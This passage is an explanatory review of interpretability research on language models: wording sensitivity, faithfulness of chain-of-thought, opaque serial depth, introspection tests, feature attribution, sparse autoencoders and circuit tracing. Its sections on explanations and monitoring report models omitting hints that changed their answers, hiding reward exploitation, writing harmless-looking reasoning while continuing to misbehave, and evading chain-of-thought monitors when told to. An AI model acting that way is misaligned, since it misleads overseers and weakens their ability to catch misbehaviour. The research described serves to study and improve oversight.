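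The comparison is inexact. The human score includes disagreement between people as well as any effect of wording, which makes the models' instability look even worse. But annotators could have remembered items from earlier versions of the instructions, while the models started afresh with each prompt. The human score also ranges from 0.63 to 0.80 depending on the measure of agreement, and the models' agreement after rewording is 0.24 in the text but 0.40 in the detailed results. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that most of the models' inconsistency goes beyond ordinary human sensitivity to wording.

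### What "relies on surface language" can mean

Critics who say that language models rely on surface language usually mean more than that a model has only the words of the prompt to work with. They could mean that a model retrieves a fact only when the request resembles the sentence it learned the fact from, which was true of the statement-only copy of Pythia. They could also mean that a model has memorised the answer to a particular exam question and fails when the question is reworded. Reddy and Karmakar suspect this of current models, though their evidence is thin.

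A model whose answer changes with the wording may still have knowledge that doesn't depend on the wording. The statement-only copy got every capital wrong in the list form, but replacing one hidden state recovered nearly all of them. However, a model that fails in one wording and succeeds in another may have guessed correctly.

The phrase is also too vague to help a developer choose a remedy. A model that never learned a fact needs training on it, but one that can't retrieve the fact through a list may only need practice with lists. Jang and colleagues found that writing 20% of the new facts in the five request forms raised retrieval of the other facts through the list form from zero to 74.4%. Doing this for 5% of the facts raised it to 38.1%, but writing ordinary paraphrases for the same 5% share raised it only to 0.3%. Adding paraphrases is therefore not always enough, and the developer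 has to include the kinds of request that users will make.

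## What a model's own explanation of its answer is worth

Asking a model why it gave an answer is much easier than swapping its hidden states, and the model will nearly always give a reason. But that reason may be plausible without being faithful, meaning that it sounds right but doesn't identify what caused the answer.

### Explanations before and after the answer

If a user asks "Why?" after getting the answer "Austin", the model processes the question, its own answer and the new request, and writes a likely continuation. Its training text contains many examples of people giving reasons, so it can write "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" whether or not its layers represented Texas as an intermediate step when it first answered. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) warns that such explanations are often plausible but may have nothing to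 do with the computation behind the answer. People do this too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites 1977 experiments by Nisbett and Wilson in which participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than a later explanation, because the model writes it before the answer, so the reasoning can cause the answer. But the model may already favour "Austin" at the question mark and then write reasoning that leads there. The attention heads that help to produce the answer can also draw directly on the question and ignore the reasoning. Training does little to prevent this. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (Liu, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers reward models for right answers, whether or not those answers depend on the reasoning.

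### Planting a hint

Researchers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they test its explanation by introducing a cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, and ask again with a hint that favours a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention it.

In an early test of models' explanations in 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the right answer was always the first option. The models then favoured the first option, but generally justified their choices with other reasons.

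In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models by adding six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU and GPQA. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the omissions were not simply due to lack of space. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) gives the rate in the same study as 1% to 20%, perhaps because it refers to particular kinds of hint rather than the averages. Chen and colleagues also found that models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

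In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the experiment with twelve open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026. He asked each model 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all favouring the same randomly chosen wrong option. The table shows the five hints that added text to the prompt. The third column is the approximate share of all hinted questions on which the model switched to the wrong option, and the fourth is the share of those switches in which its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

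| Hint | What the prompt claimed | Switched | Acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | The model chose this option in a previous conversation | 11% | 35.5% |
| Expert | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 34% | 53.9% |
| Metadata | Tags in the prompt list this as the answer key | 26% | 69.9% |
| Grader | The automatic grading system expects this letter | 47% | 77.7% |
| Stolen key | Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 54% | 79.4% |

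Overall, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash had the lowest rate, 39.7%, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale the highest, 89.9%. A model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

These figures are much higher than Anthropic's, but they don't show that models have become more candid. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 39% of the time in Anthropic's study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment, and possible updates to the model.

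The results depend heavily on the definition. Young's main figures come from another model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and had three models judge the unclear cases. For the expert hint, the first method gave 53.9% and the second 97.3%. Reasoning can contain the word "professor" without treating the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

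Some of the answers may also have changed by chance. Young ran each prompt once, and answers switched on about 3% of questions with his sixth hint, which only moved the wrong option to position A. If chance caused as many switches with the earlier-answer hint, it would explain 186 of the 650 cases, and the acknowledgment rate in the rest would be about 50% instead of 35.5%.

Users who see only the final reply learn much less. The keyword search found mentions of the hint in 87.5% of the models' chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final replies. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final replies. Young interprets this as suppression, but he prompted the models to select exactly one answer, so some replies may have left out the hint because they were short.

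Nobody seems to have published comparable rates for the leading closed models of 2026.

### Omissions and false explanations

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test wrongly counts incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A chain of thought has to compress a computation spread over many layers and positions into a few sentences, so it always leaves something out.

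They first ran the test on three small models, and the reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of cases. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots, which changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings. The reasoning had therefore affected those answers even though it didn't mention the hint.

A hint can influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. If a user mentions that a professor favours option B, the model may write an argument for B and then choose B because of that argument. The argument did lead to the answer, but a reader would not learn from it that the professor's opinion led the model to argue for B.

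Zaman and Srivastava also sampled 128 replies to each question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 replies mentioned the hint was close to 90% for Gemma-3-4B and below 50% for the other two models. With hints in metadata or visual marks, extra samples made little difference. They take the increase in mentions with more samples as evidence that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a model that mentions a hint 13.4% of the time has a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent tries, and a user normally reads one reply. The distinction between unfaithful and incomplete reasoning is fair, but it doesn't help someone who is reading the reasoning to find out what influenced the answer.

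### Deleting, replacing and rewording the reasoning

Researchers can test more directly whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by changing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them and added mistakes to them. The effect on the answer varied a great deal from task to task.

Liu and colleagues turned three such changes into scores. Suppose a model's reasoning is "Dallas is in Texas. The capital of Texas is Austin."

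- **Deleting it** tests whether the model needed to write any reasoning. If "Austin" is just as probable without it, the reasoning may only justify an answer the model had already reached.
- **Replacing it** with reasoning of the same length about something else, such as calendar dates, tests whether the content matters. If "Austin" is still as probable, the model used the extra tokens only as an opportunity for more computation.
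- **Rewording it** tests whether the model relies on its meaning. If a paraphrase makes "Austin" much less probable, the original wording may have carried information that a reader could not see.

Liu and colleagues compare the probability $p$ of the answer after the original reasoning with its probability $p'$ after the change. For deletion, the score is

$$\text{Necessity}=\frac{\log p-\log p'}{-(\log p+\log p')}$$

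If deleting the reasoning lowers the probability of "Austin" from 90% to 30%, the score is 0.84, close to the maximum of 1. But a drop from 99.9% to 99% still scores 0.82, even though the model hardly needed the reasoning. The scores are therefore hard to interpret without the probabilities.

To check the scores, Liu and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-weight model to have particular faults. One copy, for example, wrote its reasoning in a fixed code, and another wrote irrelevant reasoning before the right answer. The researchers report that the scores detected the faults and distinguished between them. Faults that arise in ordinary training may be less clear-cut.

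The later steps in a chain of thought can also have no effect on the answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes an experiment in which researchers corrupted individual steps and measured the change in the answer's margin. Corrupting steps after about 70% to 85% of the chain had no effect. The final part of a long chain of thought may therefore only restate a conclusion the model had already reached.

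### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Visible reasoning is still useful because a standard language model can't do a long sequence of dependent steps without writing some of them down. Within the network, information moves up through the layers and forward to later positions, but never from the last layer back to the first. To continue a computation that has reached the last layer, the model has to produce a token, which then enters the first layer as part of the text.

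The two steps from Dallas to Texas to Austin fit easily into one pass through the layers. A task with thousands of steps may not fit if each step needs the result of the one before, because the model's many attention heads and neurons can't work on those steps at the same time.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure how much sequential computation a model can do between readable tokens. They break the computation into simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and count the longest sequence in which each operation needs the result of the one before. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a machine can add two pairs at once and then add the two sums. Adding $n$ numbers takes about $\log_2 n$ steps.

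The smallest example is a network with one input, two layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first layer takes two steps, one to multiply by the weights and one to apply the nonlinear function. The second takes four, because it also needs two steps to add four numbers. The output takes three, one to multiply and two to add. The opaque serial depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives upper limits from 4,490 for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest.

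These limits may help explain the results of the hint tests. Copying an option that a professor favours takes few steps, so a model can do it without writing anything about the professor. A long plan would be harder to carry out without leaving a trace in the text. If so, a chain of thought is better evidence of how a model solved a hard problem than of what influenced its choice of answer.

### How much can happen without text

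The measure depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) proposed a rule in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. The authors, most of them at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, treat a model's output as a readable break in the computation if it meets three conditions:

- The model learned to produce this kind of output from material people can understand, such as text or computer code.
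- Developers have not added new kinds of output, such as raw activations or tokens with no human meaning.
- Developers have not changed the model so that it treats its tokens as some other kind of data.

The depth is then the length of the longest path between such breaks. They allow any operation on two 32-bit numbers to count as one step, and limit the whole computation to $10^{26}$ operations. Without a limit, a gigantic table that listed the answer to every possible input would make any model look shallow. For a standard language model, the result is roughly

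$$\text{depth}\approx L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the length of the hidden state and $S$ is the number of tokens in the text. The brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the length of the hidden state adds only 240. Models can therefore become much wider without doing much more reasoning out of sight. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues count operations differently, so their figures for Gemma are not directly comparable.)

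Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. The figure has grown slowly in recent years, but a different architecture could raise it quickly. Some experimental models feed their last hidden state back into the first layer instead of producing a token. If the model in the example did this 1,000 times, its depth would rise from 4,920 to nearly 5 million. A looped model, which runs its layers several times before each token, would bring a smaller increase. Three loops would triple the depth.

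The measure gives an upper limit on what a model could do without text, but it doesn't show whether the text is accurate. Sheffield and colleagues wanted developers to be able to calculate the measure before training, so it counts reasoning as readable even if training garbles it.

### Monitoring the reasoning

A model's written reasoning can help a reader catch misbehaviour if it contains enough evidence to notice the problem, even when it doesn't fully describe the computation. Researchers call this property monitorability. One measure of it multiplies the share of bad cases that a monitor catches by the share of harmless cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

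Liu and colleagues summarise OpenAI research which found that reading a model's chain of thought can catch far more misbehaviour than watching only its actions. But when developers penalised models for writing about misbehaviour, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and continued to misbehave. A developer who reads the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour therefore has to be careful about training on it.

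Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, and other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety rules. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to check models besides reading their reasoning.

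The cause of the decline is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed, and mention reports that Astra is a looped model. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said only that the company's current frontier models are within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth. Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, since those may have been shallower than GPT-4.

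### Whether models can report their internal states

An explanation written after the answer would be worth more if the model had access to what had happened inside it. A model can sometimes describe itself correctly without such access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an experiment in which a model correctly reported whether its sampling temperature was high or low. A different model could judge the first model's temperature just as well from the prompt and the text alone, so the first model probably relied on the text too.

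*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first released by Anthropic in 2025) used a test that someone reading only the conversation couldn't pass. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a list of numbers that stood for dust. He then added this list to the model's hidden states during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

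Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials when the injection used the layer and strength that worked best. For a trial to count, the model had to report the injection before it mentioned the concept, so that it could not infer the injection from its own words. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections did not make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions more often, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the result.

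A "yes" from this model is therefore strong evidence of an injection, but a "no" is only weak evidence against one. If half of all trials contain an injection and the model detects 20% of them, a "no" lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. Lindsey had also told the model that injections were possible. When asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the model gave 2 replies out of 50 that suggested it had noticed the concept.

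Researchers disagree about how far the result extends to other models. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) ran a similar test on small open models and found that injections raised the "yes" score just as much for a control question whose correct answer was no. In those models, a bias toward "yes", which Lindsey had ruled out for Opus, explained the whole effect. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) goes further, concluding that there is no evidence that such reports track changes to hidden states.

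However, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that Gemma3-27B detected 10.8% of the concepts injected into its activations, with no false alarms. The version without instruction tuning claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, so the ability to tell the difference came from later training. That training also seems to hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the direction in the model's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose to 63.8% and false alarms to 7.3%. They suspect that developers teach models to deny having thoughts, in which case a model's denial may reflect its training more than its internal state.

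Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinarily asking a model to explain its answer. He inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's reply, where it made no sense, and then asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. When he also added the concept of bread to the hidden states before the reply, the model said it had meant to write the word. So its account of the word depended partly on its earlier internal state, not just on the text. But noticing that a word was out of place is much easier than identifying why it gave one answer rather than another.

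Explanations can also be tested by whether they help others predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that other models predicted a model's behaviour better when they were given its explanations of that behaviour. These explanations helped more than ones a different model wrote from the inputs and outputs alone, even when that model was stronger. The advantage also held for Gemma 3 models, which had no chain of thought to consult. This is good evidence that models' explanations contain some information about the models that outsiders lack. But an explanation can help predict a model's behaviour without being faithful. If a model always picked the longest option and explained that it preferred detailed answers, its explanation would predict its choices well even though it was choosing by length.

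## What attribution and internal analysis can show

A model's explanation of its own answer is only a claim about what caused that answer. Researchers can test the claim by changing the prompt and measuring how the answer changes, or by reading and altering the model's activations.

### Crediting an answer to words in the prompt

Input attribution divides the credit for an answer among the words of the prompt. The simplest method is to delete a word and measure how far the answer's score falls, using either the probability of "Austin" or its margin over "Houston" as the score. Deleting "Dallas" from the Dallas question should lower the score a lot. But if the question were about the state containing Dallas and Houston, either city would be enough to identify Texas. Deleting only one would change little, so neither would get much credit.

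Gradients need less computation, because one backward pass through the network shows how fast the score changes with each word's embedding. However, a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes, and replacing one word with another is a large change.

Shapley values allow for overlap between words by averaging over many versions of the prompt. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share out the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Here the players are the words and the winnings are the answer's score. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

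$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ words, $S$ is a group of words without $i$, and $v(S)$ is the score when the prompt contains only the words in $S$. The bracket is the amount that $i$ adds to the group. The fraction is the chance that exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$ if someone adds the words to the prompt in random order.

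Suppose a prompt has two words, A and B. The answer scores 0 with neither word, 0.2 with A alone, 0.4 with B alone and 1.0 with both.

| Order of adding the words | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B, then A | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The two Shapley values add up to the full score of 1.0. Deleting one word at a time from the complete prompt would instead credit A with 0.6 and B with 0.8. These add up to 1.4 because both include the 0.4 that the words contribute only when they appear together. The Shapley values split this 0.4 equally.

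Splitting the words' joint effect between them loses information. If another model scored 0.4 with A alone, 0.6 with B alone and 1.0 with both, its Shapley values would also be 0.4 and 0.6, although its words contribute separately. Deleting A would leave that model with a score of 0.6 and the original one with 0.4, a difference that can't be predicted from the Shapley values. A word that affects the score can even get a value of zero, for example if it raises the score by 0.3 on its own and lowers it by 0.3 beside the other word.

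Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation. A prompt of 30 words has more than a billion subsets, so researchers usually estimate the values from a sample of them. They also have to decide how to represent a missing word. Deleting a word can leave a broken sentence, while replacing it makes the result depend on the replacement.

### What attributions cannot predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this kind of failure is general. Their theorem, which appeared in the journal PNAS in 2024, covers every attribution method with two properties:

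- A complete method gives attributions that add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline, a set of inputs chosen for comparison.
- A linear method treats each feature separately whenever the model does. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

SHAP, the best-known method based on Shapley values, has both properties. So does integrated gradients, which follows a straight line from a baseline input $b$ to the actual input $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

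$$\phi_j=(x_j-b_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b+\alpha(x-b)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Suppose a model scores loan applications on income alone. An applicant who earns $40,000 scores 0.7, and the baseline applicant, who earns $20,000, scores 0.4. Any complete method must give income an attribution of 0.3. The score might still be rising at $40,000, or it might have peaked at $35,000 and begun to fall. The attribution is 0.3 either way, so it doesn't show whether a higher income would raise the applicant's score.

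Bilodeau and colleagues showed that networks with many features have the same problem. They imagined a user who has only the attributions and must decide between two possible behaviours near a particular input, such as a rising score and a falling one. Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a falling score, and specificity is the chance of recognising a rising one, each for the model on which the user does worst. For any complete and linear method, and any rule for interpreting its results,

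$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

Tossing a coin already reaches this limit, with 50% for both. A user who recognised every falling score would have a specificity of zero. The proof works because, for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some fairly simple function has both, and neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions.

This is a worst-case result, and ordinary training might rarely produce the functions in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets of tables and images. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at finding which direction to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients and other local methods could do better on simple tables, but on images every method was close to chance.

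The theorem rules out some common conclusions unless the user makes further assumptions about the model. A positive attribution doesn't show that more of a feature would raise the output, and an attribution of zero doesn't show that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials study that treated Shapley values near zero as evidence that some entry criteria had no effect on the survival results. The attributions still correctly divide the difference between the output and the baseline, and gradients remain reliable for small enough changes.

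*Impossibility Theorems* did not test text, and its proof assumes inputs that vary continuously, though Bilodeau and colleagues think it would also work for inputs with more than a few separate values. Their theorem does concern questions like what a rewording would do. They recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model many times. A user can find out whether "Which city" gives a different answer from "What" by trying both.

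*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a related result for much simpler functions, with only one group of correlated features, and proposes giving credit to groups as well as individual features. In the two-word example, an attribution could give 0.2 to A, 0.4 to B and 0.4 to the pair. That would distinguish the two models, but a 30-word prompt has 435 pairs and many larger groups.

### Probes and patching

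Attribution to words leaves out everything that happens between the prompt and the answer. Researchers have four main methods for studying that part.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations from labelled texts | A score for one property | Accuracy on new texts |
| Activation patching | Two prompts and a part of the model to swap | The change in the answer | The same swap with unrelated activations |
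| Sparse autoencoder | Activations from a large collection of text | A set of features and their strengths | Accuracy of reconstruction, and usefulness in other tasks |
| Attribution graph | One prompt, its answer and a more readable copy of the model | A diagram of the features that led to the answer | Changes to the same features in the original model |

A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state $h$ as its input. In the most common form, the probability that the text has some property is

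$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where training on labelled examples sets the list of numbers $w$ and the constant $b$. The formula that Venkatesh trained to recover the number of apples in a list was a similar kind of probe. Probes are cheap, but someone has to choose the property and collect the labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, also point out that a probe may recover information that the model contains but doesn't use.

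Activation patching tests use directly. Jang and colleagues relied on it when they copied a hidden state from one request into another and recovered the invented capitals. A common way to report the effect is the share of the lost margin that comes back:

$$\text{recovery}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{failing}}}{m_{\text{working}}-m_{\text{failing}}}$$

If the margin is 2 for a wording that works, −1 for one that fails and 0.5 after the patch, the patch recovers 50% of the difference. A large recovery shows that the activation can change this answer. A recovery near zero is harder to interpret, since other parts of the model may do the same job.

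### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller kind of network that researchers train on a model's hidden states. It converts each hidden state $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f$, then tries to rebuild the hidden state from them:

$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}h+b),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}f$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training typically penalises both errors in the rebuilt state $\hat h$ and having many features active at once. Given enough examples of activity in the two neurons that stored bread, Tuesday and violin, an autoencoder with three features might find the three directions. The method was a response to superposition, so Cammarata's challenge weakens one reason for using it.

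A good reconstruction doesn't show that the features are the ones the model uses. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues argued that useful features should at least improve performance on a real task, and chose probing as that task (*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, 2025). They collected 113 labelled text datasets for tasks such as recognising front-page headlines or deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran their main experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the core ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

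For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues found the autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes, and trained a probe on 16 or 128 of them. The alternatives included logistic regression on the hidden state and several other standard classifiers. The researchers selected the method that did best on separate validation data, as a practitioner might, because choosing by test results would have favoured whichever approach had more versions to try. They then compared the results with and without autoencoder probes among the options.

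With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered average performance. The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways where readable features might have helped. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class rare, mislabelled some examples, or tested the probes on a different kind of text, for example in another language. The autoencoder probes gave no consistent improvement in any of these conditions. They had also looked promising for spotting mislabelled data and misleading patterns, but simpler methods worked about as well.

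This is strong evidence against using these autoencoders to detect a property when labels are available. The result isn't very surprising, because an autoencoder calculates its features from the hidden state, so it can't add information and could help only by arranging what is there more conveniently. The comparison is less relevant to exploration, where nobody yet knows what to look for. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can produce a candidate property without labels, though someone must then work out what the candidate means and test it.

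### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph combines features like these into a diagram of how a model reached one answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) made such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They first trained a replacement for its feed-forward networks, made of 30 million features that people could often interpret. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method and demonstrates it on an 18-layer model.

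The replacement doesn't reproduce the original activations exactly, so the researchers add error nodes that make up the difference for each prompt. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but their size shows how much the explanation leaves out. The researchers also copy the original model's attention patterns and hold them fixed. They then calculate how strongly each feature affected other features and the answer, discard the weak connections, and group related features by hand.

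For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph contained the path Amodei described, from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the first path, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features weakened, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

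These tests are good evidence that the model used an intermediate step for this prompt. The researchers chose their groups of features before they saw the results, so they could not adjust the groups to fit them. Some of the effects on other features are less informative because the method fixes activations in the earlier layers, which guarantees agreement there. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

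A graph can also reveal a cause before it shows in the text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to write the second line of a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break. Changing those features changed the ending of the second line. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing, and the published examples were selected from these successes. The figure is a rough personal judgement, and it doesn't mean that the method explains a quarter of Claude's answers.

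Holding attention fixed is especially limiting when studying wording, because a longer wording can change how much of a head's attention goes to "Dallas". Each wording's graph would take its own attention pattern as given, so comparing the graphs could show the effects of the change in attention but not its cause.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that makes attribution graphs for popular open-weight models. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and other groups have since replicated and extended the work, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models. Outsiders need open-weight models for this research because they can't run such experiments on a closed model like Claude.

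### Reading the words a model is ready to use

Gurnee and colleagues developed a cheaper method, the Jacobian lens, which produces a list of words instead of a diagram. It improves on the logit lens, which Yu and colleagues used and which often gives meaningless results in the earlier layers. Before applying the final table of weights, the Jacobian lens converts the hidden state into the form that the last layer uses:

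$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell)=\operatorname{softmax}\big(W_U\,\operatorname{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The derivative measures how a small change to the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would affect the final hidden state at the same or a later position $t'$. The average runs over positions and 1,000 sample prompts. "Norm" is the model's usual rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the final matrix that turns a hidden state into logits. Averaging removes much of what is specific to one prompt, so the highest-scoring words are those that the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later.

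When the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of a Claude model, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant", and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this kind of swap on 50 factual questions with an unstated intermediate step. The answer changed to match the new step in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

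The direction for "ant" might already have contained some of the answer "6", in which case the experiment would not show an intermediate step. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared swapping the intermediate step with swapping the answer directly. Swapping the intermediate step took effect earlier in the network, by a median of about 17% of its depth, so the model probably represented the animal before it worked out the number of legs.

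The lens captures at most 10% of the variation in activations, but that part can have a large effect. On 90 questions, the researchers built a probe direction for each intermediate step and split it into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. Swapping the verbal part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when they also prevented the swap from indirectly changing the verbal part.

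Some of a model's work bypasses this verbal part. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

Models seem able to do some tasks, including one-step recall of facts, without using the verbal part. The lens may therefore be more useful for studying the Dallas question, which needs the unstated step "Texas", than a direct question about the capital of Texas. It might clearly show that a rewording made the model lose "Texas", but it might not show a failure to recall a well-known capital. Nobody appears to have tested the lens on a large set of rewordings that change the answer.

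Gurnee and colleagues describe other gaps. The lens shows only concepts that fit in one token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its lists don't show how the words relate, and some make no sense to a reader. It also reveals little in roughly the first third of the layers, where Liu and Chu found that two wordings already begin to differ. Gurnee and colleagues consider the method useful for monitoring a model but not sufficient by itself.

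### Circuits for one prompt and its rewordings

In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) look for the connections that produce a model's answer to one prompt, without training a replacement model. They treat each attention head and feed-forward network as a node, and each route from one node's output to a later node as a connection. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, has 386,713 connections by this count.

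To score a connection, they make a corrupted version of the question, without the clue that leads to the answer. They then replace what passes along one connection with what would pass along it for the corrupted question:

$$a_e=L\big(M(q\mid e\leftarrow e')\big)-L\big(M(q)\big)$$

Here $L$ measures performance, such as the margin between the right answer and a wrong one, for the model $M$ on question $q$. The term $e\leftarrow e'$ stands for the replacement. If performance falls a lot, the connection matters. Testing every connection this way would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so Wu and Barez estimate all the scores together with a version of integrated gradients. They keep the highest-scoring connections and check how well this reduced network reproduces the full model's performance on the question:

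$$\text{NDF}=1-\min\left(\left|\frac{L(M(q))-L(C(q))}{L(M(q))-L(M(q'))}\right|,\,1\right)$$

Suppose $L$ is 0.6 for the full model, 0.1 for the corrupted question $q'$ and 0.4 for the reduced network $C$. The reduced network is 0.2 below the full model, and the corrupted question is 0.5 below it, so the network scores $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6$. A network that overshot to 0.8 would also score 0.6. Wu and Barez designed the measure this way because an older one could give values far above 1 or below 0.

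When researchers used only the original wording of multiple-choice questions from MMLU to find the important connections, the reduced network needed about 200,000 of them, or 52% of the total, to reach an average score of 0.6. They then had GPT-4o write nine rewordings of each question, scored the connections separately for every wording, and built ten networks. They kept the network that best reproduced the answer to the original question. This method reached the same average score with only 5,000 connections, or 1.3% of the total.

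Encouragingly, connections found from a rewording can reproduce the answer to the original wording. But taking the best of ten attempts improves the result even if each attempt contains a lot of random error, and Wu and Barez compare the process to a lottery. Averaging the scores over all the wordings should have reduced random error, but it did no better than using the original wording alone. Wu and Barez suggest that averaging may discard connections that matter only for the original wording.

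They also found that, in GPT-2 Small, the 500-connection networks for one sentence and the network for the whole task all shared 66 connections. Networks chosen at random from the model's 32,491 connections would almost never share that many. The "paraphrases" in this test were other sentences that required the same skill, not rewordings of the same sentence. The result therefore shows a shared core for a skill, but only suggests one for different wordings of a question.

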